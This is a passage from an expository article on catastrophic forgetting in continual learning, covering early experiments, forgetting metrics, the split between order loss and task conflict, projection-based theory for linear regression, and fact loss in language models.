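# Catastrophic interference in continual learning, and whether closed-form least-squares memories avoid it

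## What catastrophic interference is and how it is measured

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it learned from earlier data when it trains on new data. Psychologists who used such networks as models of human memory described it in 1989 and 1990. It is now a central problem in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving in sequence. Most remedies only reduce the loss, but proponents of closed-form least-squares memories say that these prevent it. These methods keep running sums over all the data they have seen and use them to solve a least-squares equation for the network's weights.

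Whether closed-form least-squares memories avoid forgetting depends on what "forget" means. A model trained on tasks in sequence may make more errors on the old tasks than it would have if trained on all the data at once. A model may also make errors on old tasks even when trained on all the data at once, because fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse. Much of the confusion about least-squares memories comes from failing to distinguish these two sources of error.

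Catastrophic interference matters in practice for AI systems meant to keep learning after release. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that training an expensive network further on new data alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain from scratch on all the data. According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, scale and pretraining greatly reduce interference in large language models but do not eliminate it.

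### Weights, features and the ridge solution

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each connection between layers has a strength, called its weight, and training searches for good values of these weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the targets. In a gradient step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these effects.

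It is useful to cut a network in two. The backbone is the stack of layers that computes, for each input, a vector x of d numbers called features. The head is the final layer, which turns features into outputs. If training no longer changes the backbone, the features are frozen and only the head still learns. When the head is a single matrix W, with output xW, no gradient steps are needed. Put the feature vectors of a batch in the rows of a matrix X and the targets in the rows of Y. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the size of the weights, then has the solution

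W = (G + λI)⁻¹M, with G = ΣXᵀX and M = ΣXᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and the sums run over all batches so far. A new batch simply adds to G and M. A least-squares memory is any store that keeps these two sums, or an equivalent, and reads out through this formula.

Here, a task is a batch of training data that arrives together and is then no longer available. Sequential training fits one task after another. The joint solution is the model fitted to the data from all tasks at once, and it is the standard for judging sequential methods.

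Every sequential learner has to balance keeping what it has learned against learning something new, which psychologists call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, describe the two extremes. A model that never changes keeps its old abilities but may fail on the new task, while a model trained to convergence on the new data may lose its old abilities. They trace the idea to Adaline, a single-layer network that the engineers Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, whose learning rule corrects the current error while disturbing existing responses as little as possible.

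### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network to add. Murre (1992) reports in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* that it had 28 input units, 50 units in the hidden layer between input and output, and 24 output units. Training began with the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9. Once the network had mastered them, McCloskey and Cohen switched its training to the "twos" and kept testing it on the ones.

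Murre reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single run through the twos and to 30% after two runs. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that they then fell to 20% within five runs, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. French's list of twos includes 1+2 and 2+1, which also belong to the ones, whereas Murre says that the twos excluded them. If French is right, the network for a time could not answer two sums that it was still practising.

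McCloskey and Cohen also compared their network with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective (such as "dax" and "regal"), then new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. The network, trained on a similar pair of lists, forgot the first almost completely before it got anything on the second right. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of this contrast with human memory.

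Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result with networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A second, less discussed problem was that their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones fell, or rose and fell irregularly, as learning went on. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with a previously learned memory and one with added context, but none solved the problems.

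Researchers had expected new learning to disturb old learning somewhat, but the size of the effect surprised them. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

The networks forgot because of the training schedule, not because they were too small to hold everything. Training on new patterns overwrote weights that the old answers depended on. Murre notes that McCloskey and Cohen's network had no trouble when it was trained on the whole set of sums in mixed order. In his own simulations, a network learned ten random patterns one at a time, each to a strict criterion, and afterwards reproduced them worse than an untrained network would have. Enlarging its hidden layer from 5 to 20 units made little difference and, if anything, hurt recall slightly.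 Rehearsing three or four randomly chosen old patterns alongside each new one helped a great deal.

How much the networks appeared to forget also depended on the test. The early studies counted a pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings by timing how long a network took to relearn what it seemed to have lost. Their network relearned the ones sums faster than it learned a new set, the threes, so some trace of the ones had survived. French adds that later work found that networks sometimes forgot without showing such savings.

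### Order loss and task conflict

The addition network could learn the ones and twos together, so its failure on the ones came from the order of the data. A better method could in principle have avoided it. But if one task pairs an input with the answer 0 and another pairs the same input with the answer 1, no single set of weights can satisfy both, whatever order the data come in.

To keep the two apart, write eᵢ(W) for the error on task i of a model with weights W. Let W_seq be the result of sequential training, W_joint the joint solution, and Wᵢ the same kind of model fitted to task i alone. Then

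- order loss on task i = eᵢ(W_seq) − eᵢ(W_joint)
- task conflict on task i = eᵢ(W_joint) − eᵢ(Wᵢ)

Order loss is the part of the error on old tasks that exists only because the data came in sequence. It is zero when the sequential result equals the joint solution. Task conflict is the error that remains even in the joint solution because one set of weights has to fit all tasks. The total error on task i, eᵢ(W_seq), is the sum of order loss, task conflict and eᵢ(Wᵢ), the error the model would make on that task in any case.

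An invented example with a single weight w separates task conflict from order loss. The input is always 1, and the target is 0 in task 1 and 1 in task 2. Each task has one example, and there is no penalty. After task 1, the best weight is w = 0, with no error. Gradient training on task 2 alone then moves w to 1, which raises the squared error on task 1 to 1. The joint solution is w = ½, with a squared error of ¼ on each task. Task conflict therefore accounts for ¼ of the final error on task 1, and order loss accounts for the other ¾.

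A least-squares memory would give exactly w = ½, with no order loss, but its error on task 1 would rise from 0 to ¼. This counts as forgetting under the usual definition, which is a rise in error on an earlier task caused by learning later ones. Peng and Vidal warn more generally that recursive least squares, which updates the old ridge solution to the new one exactly, may give a poor estimate for every task when the tasks' solutions lie far apart.

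Either quantity can be negative on a particular task. In the example, sequential training has an error of 0 on task 2, while the joint solution has an error of ¼. But its total error on both tasks' training data cannot be lower than the joint solution's, because the joint solution is defined as the one that minimizes that total. If tasks are related, training on all of them may also improve performance on new examples of each, making the measured task conflict negative.

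### Three test settings

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on what it has to do at test time. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings and illustrate them with Split MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images divided into five tasks of two digits each.

In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each image comes from. If the tasks are pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), a network told that the digit is a 2 or a 3 only has to choose between those two. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the network is not told which task an image comes from. With the same digit pairs, it has to decide whether each digit is even or odd. Driving in changing weather is a more natural example. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep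 arriving and the network has to choose among all of them. Here that means all ten digits, including pairs such as 1 and 2 that never appeared in the same task. These three categories remain in general use, and *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression*, from April 2026, describes them as covering the vast majority of practical applications.

The 2022 study trained the same network sequentially and jointly, for the same total number of steps, on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides a hundred classes of colour photographs into ten tasks. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over tasks. Order loss is the gap between joint and sequential accuracy, in percentage points.

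| Setting | MNIST, sequential | MNIST, joint | Gap | CIFAR-100, sequential | CIFAR-100, joint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.32 | 99.67 | 15.35 | 61.43 | 78.78 | 17.35 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.13 | 98.59 | 38.46 | 18.42 | 46.85 | 28.43 |
| Class-incremental | 19.89 | 98.17 | 78.28 | 7.71 | 49.78 | 42.07 |

The class-incremental accuracy on MNIST is almost exactly what a network would score if it perfectly recognised only the last two digits it learned. On CIFAR-100, the backbone was trained on a separate set of photographs and then frozen, so all of the interference occurred in the layers above it.

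In the domain-incremental setting, the jointly trained network got more than half of the CIFAR-100 images wrong, and none of that error can be order loss. Some of it may come from task conflict and some from images that are hard to classify. The study's results cannot separate the two, because it trained a separate network for each task only in the task-incremental setting. In that setting, the separate networks scored 76.83%, slightly below the joint network. Sharing a network did no harm there, although each separate network was also smaller.

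A claim that a method avoids forgetting therefore means little without the setting in which it was tested. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 99.06% accuracy on MNIST in the task-incremental setting but 20.64% in the class-incremental one. In the task-incremental setting, keeping a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, and on CIFAR-100 this did better than most of the methods in the comparison.

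### From a table of errors to a score

Nearly all measures of forgetting start from one table. Its entry e(i, j) is the error on task i after training on task j. The diagonal entries e(i, i) record how well the model did on each task just after learning it, and the last column, e(i, T), records how well it does at the end of all T tasks. Average forgetting is the mean rise from one to the other over the earlier tasks:

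F = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [e(i, T) − e(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1.

Backward transfer is the same comparison using accuracy, with the sign reversed, so negative values mean forgetting and positive values mean that later tasks helped earlier ones. *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (2023) divides by T rather than the T − 1 in this formula, which makes the result slightly smaller in magnitude. Final average accuracy is the mean accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

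A learner can easily get a low forgetting score by not learning new tasks. In a made-up example, two learners face three tasks, each a choice between two equally common classes, so guessing gives 50% error. Learner A learns every task but later forgets some of what it learned. Learner B learns task 1 and then never changes.

| Error (%) | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
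| A, task 1 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A, task 2 | – | 5 | 12 |
| A, task 3 | – | – | 6 |
| B, task 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, task 2 | – | 50 | 50 |
| B, task 3 | – | – | 50 |

Average forgetting is 11 points for A and zero for B, but B never learned task 2 and so could not forget it. Final average accuracy correctly ranks A higher, at 87.3% compared with 65% for B.

*Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, includes a method called Perfect Memory that keeps all past data. Its learning curves show some mild forgetting, but the forgetting score does not reflect this because the method trained so poorly to begin with. Peng and Vidal show that, for squared errors, average forgetting is at most T/(T − 1) times the final average error over all T tasks. Low final error therefore guarantees low forgetting, but low forgetting does not guarantee low final error.

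Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) measures forgetting from the success rate just after training on a task, while *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) gives a version that measures from the highest score reached. If accuracy on a task rises from 80% to 90% with help from a later task and ends at 85%, the medical version records a loss of five points and the robot version a gain of five. *Continual World* sets negative backward transfer to zero, so a method that forgets everything can get the same backward transfer score as one that forgets nothing. For language models, *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) tracks the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It adds up the rises above the post-training level over the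 whole run, so losses count even if the model later recovers.

*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (2018) criticizes the field's almost exclusive focus on forgetting and proposes also reporting accuracy over time, transfer in both directions, memory use and compute use. These measures would reveal learner B's weakness, but they would not separate order loss from task conflict, because every entry in the table comes from the sequential run. To separate them, an experimenter also has to fit the joint solution and compare it with the sequential one on each task.

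## Why gradient training on a new task overwrites the old one

The loss measures only errors on the new task, so training overwrites weights that the old answers depend on. How much a gradient step harms the old task depends on how the two tasks' gradients align.

Let L_A(w) be the loss on an old task A and L_B(w) the loss on a new task B, for a model with weights w. A gradient step of size η on B moves the weights from w to w − η∇L_B(w). For small η, the loss on A changes by about

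ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A(w) · ∇L_B(w).

The inner product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a step on B then lowers the loss on A too. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the step raises the loss on A. If they are perpendicular, the step leaves the loss on A unchanged to first order.

In a linear model with one example per task and loss ½(xw − y)², each gradient is the error times the input. Writing r_A = x_A w − y_A for the error on A, and r_B likewise, gives

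ΔL_A ≈ −η r_A r_B (x_A · x_B).

So two inputs with no overlap cannot interfere. When training switches to B, the model has usually just learned A, so r_A is close to zero and so is the first-order change in the loss on A. But the step still shifts the model's output on A by exactly −η r_B (x_A · x_B). This shift gives r_A a sign that makes each further step on B raise the loss on A.

The same calculation works for whole batches and for training to the end. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) treats the network as linear in its weights around the old solution and derives the total change in the old task's outputs:

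Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Here r_B holds the errors on B before training on it, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the old weights. K_AB holds the overlaps between the examples of A and those of B, and K_BB the overlaps within B. For a linear head on frozen features, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives a bound on forgetting for convex losses that also depends on gradient alignment. The bound is lower when the gradients of the old and new tasks agree more during training.

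### Two tasks that one set of weights can solve

Suppose task A has one example, x = (1, 0) with target y = 1, and task B has one example, x = (0.707, 0.707) with target y = 0. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is 45°.

Training on A starts from w = (0, 0). Every gradient on A is a multiple of (1, 0), so only the first weight changes, and training converges to w = (1, 0). On B, this model predicts 0.707 instead of the target 0. Every gradient on B is a multiple of (0.707, 0.707), so training on B lowers both weights equally until the prediction reaches 0, at w = (0.5, −0.5). The model now predicts 0.5 for A, and its squared error on A has risen from 0 to 0.25.

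The weights w = (1, −1) solve both tasks, so task conflict is zero and the whole error of 0.25 is order loss. Gradient training on B could not get from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because that would require changing only the second weight.

### Training to convergence is a projection

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, built a theory of forgetting on this geometry. They studied linear models with more weights than any one task can pin down, so that each task has infinitely many perfect solutions. Gradient descent, run to convergence, picks the solution nearest to where it started. Training on task t therefore projects the weights onto that task's set of solutions:

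w_t = w_{t−1} + X_t⁺(y_t − X_t w_{t−1}),

where the rows of X_t are the task's inputs and X_t⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X_t. With one example per task, this is the method that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations one equation at a time.

This is also Widrow and Hoff's idea of learning with the least possible disturbance, if disturbance means change in the weights. But the smallest change in the weights can alter the old answers more than a larger change would. Starting from (1, 0), the nearest weights that solve B are 0.71 away and no longer solve A, while (1, −1) is 1 away and solves both.

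Now suppose that some w* solves every task. Subtracting it from both sides of the update gives

w_t − w* = P_t(w_{t−1} − w*), with P_t = I − X_t⁺X_t.

P_t is an orthogonal projection, which never makes a vector longer, so training never moves the weights further from w*. In the example, the distance to w* = (1, −1) falls from 1.41 at the start to 1 after task A and 0.71 after task B. Training on B makes the model forget part of A, even though it moves the weights closer to a solution for both tasks.

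If the tasks are repeated, the weights continue to converge. A second round of A and B takes them to (0.75, −0.75) and a third to (0.875, −0.875), halving the error on A each time. Peng and Vidal attribute this need to revisit tasks to the lack of memory, meaning that the learner stores nothing about the past except its current weights.

### How similar the tasks are

For two tasks seen once each, Evron and colleagues worked out exactly when learning the second can never harm the first, whatever the targets. Every principal angle between the spaces spanned by the two tasks' inputs must be either 0° or 90°. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other, and the rest are found by repeating the search among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The condition covers tasks with unrelated inputs, and pairs in which one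 task's inputs span a space that contains the other's.

Between these extremes there can be forgetting, and tasks A and B show how much. Keep (1, −1) as the shared solution but turn B's input to (cos θ, sin θ), so that its target becomes cos θ − sin θ. After training on A, the weights are (1, 0) and the error on B is sin θ. Training on B then subtracts sin θ · (cos θ, sin θ) from the weights, which lowers the prediction for A by sin θ cos θ. The squared error on A is therefore

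sin²θ cos²θ,

which is zero at 0° and 90° and reaches its maximum of ¼ at 45°. The factor sin θ is the size of the correction that B requires, and cos θ is the share of it that spills over onto A. Very similar tasks need little correction, and in very different ones little spills over.

Repetition changes which angle is worst. After n rounds of A and B, the squared error on A is (cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ.

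| Angle between inputs | Squared error on A after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | practically 0 |

At an angle of 10° there is little forgetting at first, but each round removes only a little of it. After ten rounds, forgetting is worst at about 13°, and this worst angle keeps shrinking with more rounds. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues had implied that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose bound in that analysis. In their own model, Doan's conclusion holds only after many repetitions.

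With more than two tasks, forgetting can be almost total. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences of k tasks in which the average error on the tasks already seen comes within about 1/√k of its maximum, even though one set of weights solves them all. This happens because consecutive tasks are very similar, so each projection brings the weights only slightly closer to w*, and because most tasks lie close to the first and nearly at right angles to the last.

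A two-dimensional calculation shows why small turns are so harmful. Suppose each task's set of solutions is a line through w*, turned by 0.9° from the one before. Each projection multiplies the distance to w* by cos 0.9°, so it brings the weights only slightly closer to w*. After a hundred turns, the line is at right angles to the first one, but the distance is still 98.8% of what it was. The squared error on the first task is then about 98% of the largest possible value, although no single step increased it much.

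### What repetition and random order can do

In this theory, forgetting is catastrophic if its worst case does not shrink to zero as training goes on. Evron and colleagues proved that it does shrink to zero when tasks repeat in a fixed cycle. For T tasks in d dimensions, the worst case after enough cycles is at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k), where k is the number of tasks trained on, counting repeats, and r is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. They also proved that no upper bound for cyclic orders can be better than a constant times T²/k.

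These bounds hold even when the weights approach w* arbitrarily slowly. When two tasks are nearly parallel, convergence is very slow, but weights that solve one task also almost solve the other.

The cyclic bounds cover the worst case, so they can be far above the actual error. For tasks of one example each, *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) replaces the factor T² with one that is at most the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of inputs. If all inputs are perpendicular to one another, this sum is zero and a single cycle solves every task. For tasks A and B, the total squared error after three rounds is 0.016, while the 2022 result bounds it at 1.33 and the new one at 0.33.

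If each step draws a task at random, the bound no longer depends on the number of tasks. Expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of independent inputs per task. This bound from 2022 is of little use for large models, because their d is very large. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the first bound that does not depend on d. It shows that fitting a whole task to convergence is the same as one step of stochastic gradient descent, with step size 1, on a modified loss. The mathematics of stochastic gradient descent then gives a worst-case bound that falls as 1/k^(1/4).

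The same paper proved that a random task order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences, even if no task repeats. Many benchmarks split a dataset into tasks at random, so the order may reduce forgetting and a method under test could get the credit. Evron and colleagues add that real tasks often change gradually, which would be a harder test.

Limiting how far the weights move on each task can improve the rate. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, added a penalty of (λ_t/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖² to each task's loss, so training no longer fits the new task completely. A well-chosen fixed penalty gives a rate of (log k)/k. A penalty that grows along the sequence gives 1/k, and in their schedule for 100 tasks the last penalty is about 50 times the first. Taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task has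 the same effect. They left open whether the penalty was necessary.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026), Dereziński and Dong reached a rate of k^(−3/4) without a penalty. In June 2026, their *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* described how they got to 1/k for the randomized Kaczmarz method. They first asked Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro to solve the problem unaided, and neither succeeded. Gemini's attempt had gaps and cited a nonexistent theorem, but it connected the problem to a branch of functional analysis. When they passed this idea to ChatGPT, it produced an elementary proof, which they checked.

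*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, October 2026) gave a simpler proof that covers a wider range of step sizes. It bounds expected forgetting after k tasks of any size, in random order, by 10R²‖w*‖²/k, where R is the largest norm of any task's data matrix. Forgetting can never exceed ½R²‖w*‖² in this setting, so a bound is informative only below that level. The new bound falls below it after 20 tasks, and the 2025 bound after more than 10,000.

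| Task order | Method | Source | Error on tasks falls at least as fast as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | plain training | Evron and colleagues, 2022 | T²/√k |
| Random | plain training | Evron and colleagues, 2022 | (d − r)/k |
| Random, with or without repeats | plain training | Evron and colleagues, 2025 | 1/k^(1/4) |
| Random | fixed penalty | Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | (log k)/k |
| Random | growing penalty | Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | 1/k |
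| Random | plain training | Schliserman and Koren, 2026 | 1/k |

Levinstein and colleagues proved that no method can beat 1/k in the worst case on the average over all tasks, because some tasks may not have come up yet. On the tasks already seen, the limit applies only to learners with little memory. They point out that a learner can keep its error on past tasks at exactly zero by storing on the order of d² numbers about them. A least-squares memory does this.

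### When the targets oppose each other

All these bounds assume joint solvability, meaning that some w* fits every task perfectly, and they scale with the size of w*. That size matters in the example if B's target stays at 0 while its input turns towards A's. The only weights that solve both tasks are then (1, −cos θ/sin θ), which is (1, −5.67) at 10°. At 0° no solution exists. The squared error on A after one round is now cos⁴θ, which is 0.94 at 10°, compared with 0.029 when the shared solution stayed at (1, −1). Similar inputs therefore cause little forgetting only if their targets are similar too.

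Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, studied two tasks with fully opposed targets in simulated electrical circuits. Each circuit was a random network of 40 nodes joined by resistors, and training adjusted how well each resistor conducted. Two nodes received fixed input voltages, and the voltage at a third was the output. The first task was to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), and the second swapped these targets. The circuit trained for 300 gradient steps on each task.

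In a representative run, training on the second task raised the loss on the first from 0.081 to 0.494, while the second task's own loss ended at 0.088. Ibrahim then varied the second task by drawing its two targets, y₁ and y₂, at random 20 times for each of ten circuits, and added a few fixed tasks. The contrast y₁ − y₂ is 1 for the first task and −1 for its exact reverse. Forgetting correlated with this contrast at −0.935, so second tasks that reversed the order of the outputs caused the most forgetting. The correlation with the initial overlap of the two tasks' gradients was weaker, at −0.691.

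Much of this pattern follows from the physics of the circuit. With only two fixed voltages, the output is always a weighted average of them, with weight p on the first and 1 − p on the second. Training can therefore change only p, however many resistors the circuit has. The loss is (1 − p)² on the first task and p² on its reverse. The reported figures fit these formulas, since a loss of 0.088 on the reversed task means p ≈ 0.30, and hence a loss of 0.49 on the first task.

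The best p for any second task depends only on that task's contrast, so a strong correlation with contrast was to be expected. The correlation would have been about −0.97 if every circuit had trained to convergence on uniformly drawn targets. Gradient overlap is a weaker predictor because both gradients are multiples of the gradient of p, so the cosine between them can only be 1 or −1. The cosine shows whether the first steps on the new task will hurt the old one, but not how far training will go in that direction.

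The joint solution is ½, as in the earlier single-weight example, and it has a loss of 0.25 on each of the two opposed tasks. The final loss on the first task is 0.494. About 0.24 of this is therefore order loss, 0.17 is task conflict, and the remaining 0.08 was there before the second task began.

Penalizing changes to the weights reduces forgetting, but the tasks still conflict, so the network learns the second one less well. When Ibrahim added a strong penalty on moving away from the first task's solution, average forgetting over 20 circuits fell from 0.257 to 0.036, but the loss on the second task rose from 0.192 to 0.456. A penalty that weighted each resistor by its importance to the first task had the same trade-off.

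Without joint solvability, no model can score perfectly on every task, so researchers need a different measure of forgetting. *PMF-CL* (2026), a paper on learning conflicting tasks, compares the model's loss on each task with the lowest loss the model could reach on that task alone. The difference includes both the loss from training order and the loss from task conflict.

The projection theory also assumes that the model is linear in its weights. This holds exactly for a linear head on frozen features, and approximately for very wide networks whose features barely change during training. In other deep networks, training on B also changes the features of A's inputs, so the overlap between the two tasks changes as the network learns.

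## What is lost when deep networks and language models forget

A network may do worse on an old task after training on a new one for any of three reasons, and the test score alone does not distinguish them. The new training may have destroyed the features that the old task depended on (lost features). The features may have survived, but the head or the form in which the network now answers no longer uses them (lost access). Or the network may be too small to hold both tasks (lack of room). Lost features and lost access are order loss, because training on both tasks together would have avoided them. Lack of room is a form of task conflict, because it also harms a network trained on both tasks together.

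### How to tell them apart

To test for lost features, an experimenter freezes the backbone after training on the new task and fits a fresh head, called a linear probe, to the old task's data. Suppose that accuracy on the old task has fallen from 95% to 40%, and that a fresh head raises it to 88%. Lost access then accounts for 48 of the 55 points and lost features for the other 7. The probe gives an upper limit on recoverable accuracy, because a head that has to serve both tasks may do worse than one fitted only to the old task.

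Another test is to measure how quickly a network relearns the old task, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with the addition network. This is less specific than a probe because relearning also changes the backbone, so a network with slightly damaged features can still relearn quickly. With a language model, researchers can also try a different prompt or train briefly on a few old examples. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which probes, new prompts or a few old examples recovered abilities that networks seemed to have lost.

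An experimenter can test whether a model forgets because it lacks capacity by varying its size or the number of facts it has to store, and checking whether forgetting grows as spare capacity shrinks. The most direct test is joint training, where the model trains on both tasks together. If it can learn both this way, it has enough capacity for them, and its forgetting must have another cause.

### Facts that disappear and come back

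Palit and colleagues designed an experiment to check whether forgotten facts were still in the network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the second. Once the model had learned all these facts, they trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again.

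When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they came only from the second half, recall of B hardly fell at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12%. Recall of A then partly recovered while the model kept training on the same new people, and later declined slowly. No fact about A had reappeared in training, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts, but answers from the other half had moved ahead of those in A's half.

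A stripped-down model explains the collapse. Each fact has a key

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e,

where the unit vector μ is the same for all facts, the random unit vector e belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state h, a normalization layer scales h to a fixed length, and a head reads out the answer. Training on n new facts b moves the hidden state of an old fact a at the rate

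dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b,

where δ_b is the gradient of the loss on fact b with respect to its hidden state. The overlap between inputs again controls the interference, as it does in a linear model. With many dimensions, k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair of facts, so all the old hidden states move together by about −α times the average of the δ_b. If the new answers all lie in one half, the gradients agree on pushing predictions towards that half, and this average is large. The old hidden states keep their positions relative to one another, but the head now favours the wrong half. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel.

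The recovery depends on the normalization layer. Let s be the size of the shared shift and σ the size of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact. The shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σγ_sh − sγ_ind.

Here γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the fact-specific parts. The shared direction can move predictions into the correct half but cannot separate the answers within it, so γ_sh soon falls to about zero. While the model still gets the new facts wrong, γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_ind turns positive and training removes the shift from both old and new facts. Without the normalization layer, the model never recovered the old facts.

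The transformer behaved as this account predicts. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the point of lowest recall of the old facts anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but it always came when the model recalled 36–44% of the new facts. Subtracting the shared change from the output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. The collapse is therefore a loss of access, while the erosion is closer to a loss of features, because small changes to each fact's own hidden state accumulate and nothing reverses them. Replaying some of the old facts during training helped mainly with the collapse. In the stripped-down model, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

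Palit and colleagues then studied OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people, with randomly chosen answers, or real products and their makers. At several points, they removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix and tested the edited model. This direction accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

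| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled (%) | After removal (%) | New facts recalled (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect on recall of the old facts. The real edit also removed many of the new facts, but it did more than undo training. When both versions recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

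With real products, the old facts never recovered on their own. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift stays useful because the kind of product is a clue to its maker, so training doesn't reverse it. If so, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly also keep the old ones hidden. But the two sets of new facts differ in other ways, and the experiment covers only one pretrained model.

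### The drop at the start of a new task

Networks can also forget old tasks temporarily, even when trained with methods meant to protect those tasks. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested image classifiers after every training step, whereas most studies test only at the end of each task. Performance on old tasks fell substantially when a new task began and then recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap. It appeared in all three test settings, both with replay of old examples and with penalties on changing the weights, and was larger when the tasks were less alike.

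Replaying all the old data does not remove the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), a network trained at each stage on all the data from every task so far, and its accuracy on the first task still dropped severely when a new task arrived. *Chunking* (2023) reports similar drops when the new data came from the same distribution as the old. The usual explanation is that the new data produce large gradients because the network does badly on them at first, while the old data produce gradients close to zero because the network has just fitted them, so the new data dominate the first steps.

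The stability gap also occurs outside image classifiers. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a case in the continued pretraining of language models. Pusch and Sabatelli (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found it in agents that learn from rewards, which sometimes recovered only partially.

A score taken at the end of each task misses most of this loss, but the loss matters for a system that people use while it is still learning. Aiming for the joint solution does not protect the old tasks during training, because gradient training has to pass through intermediate weights to reach that solution. A closed-form method computes the new solution directly.

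### When a model runs out of room

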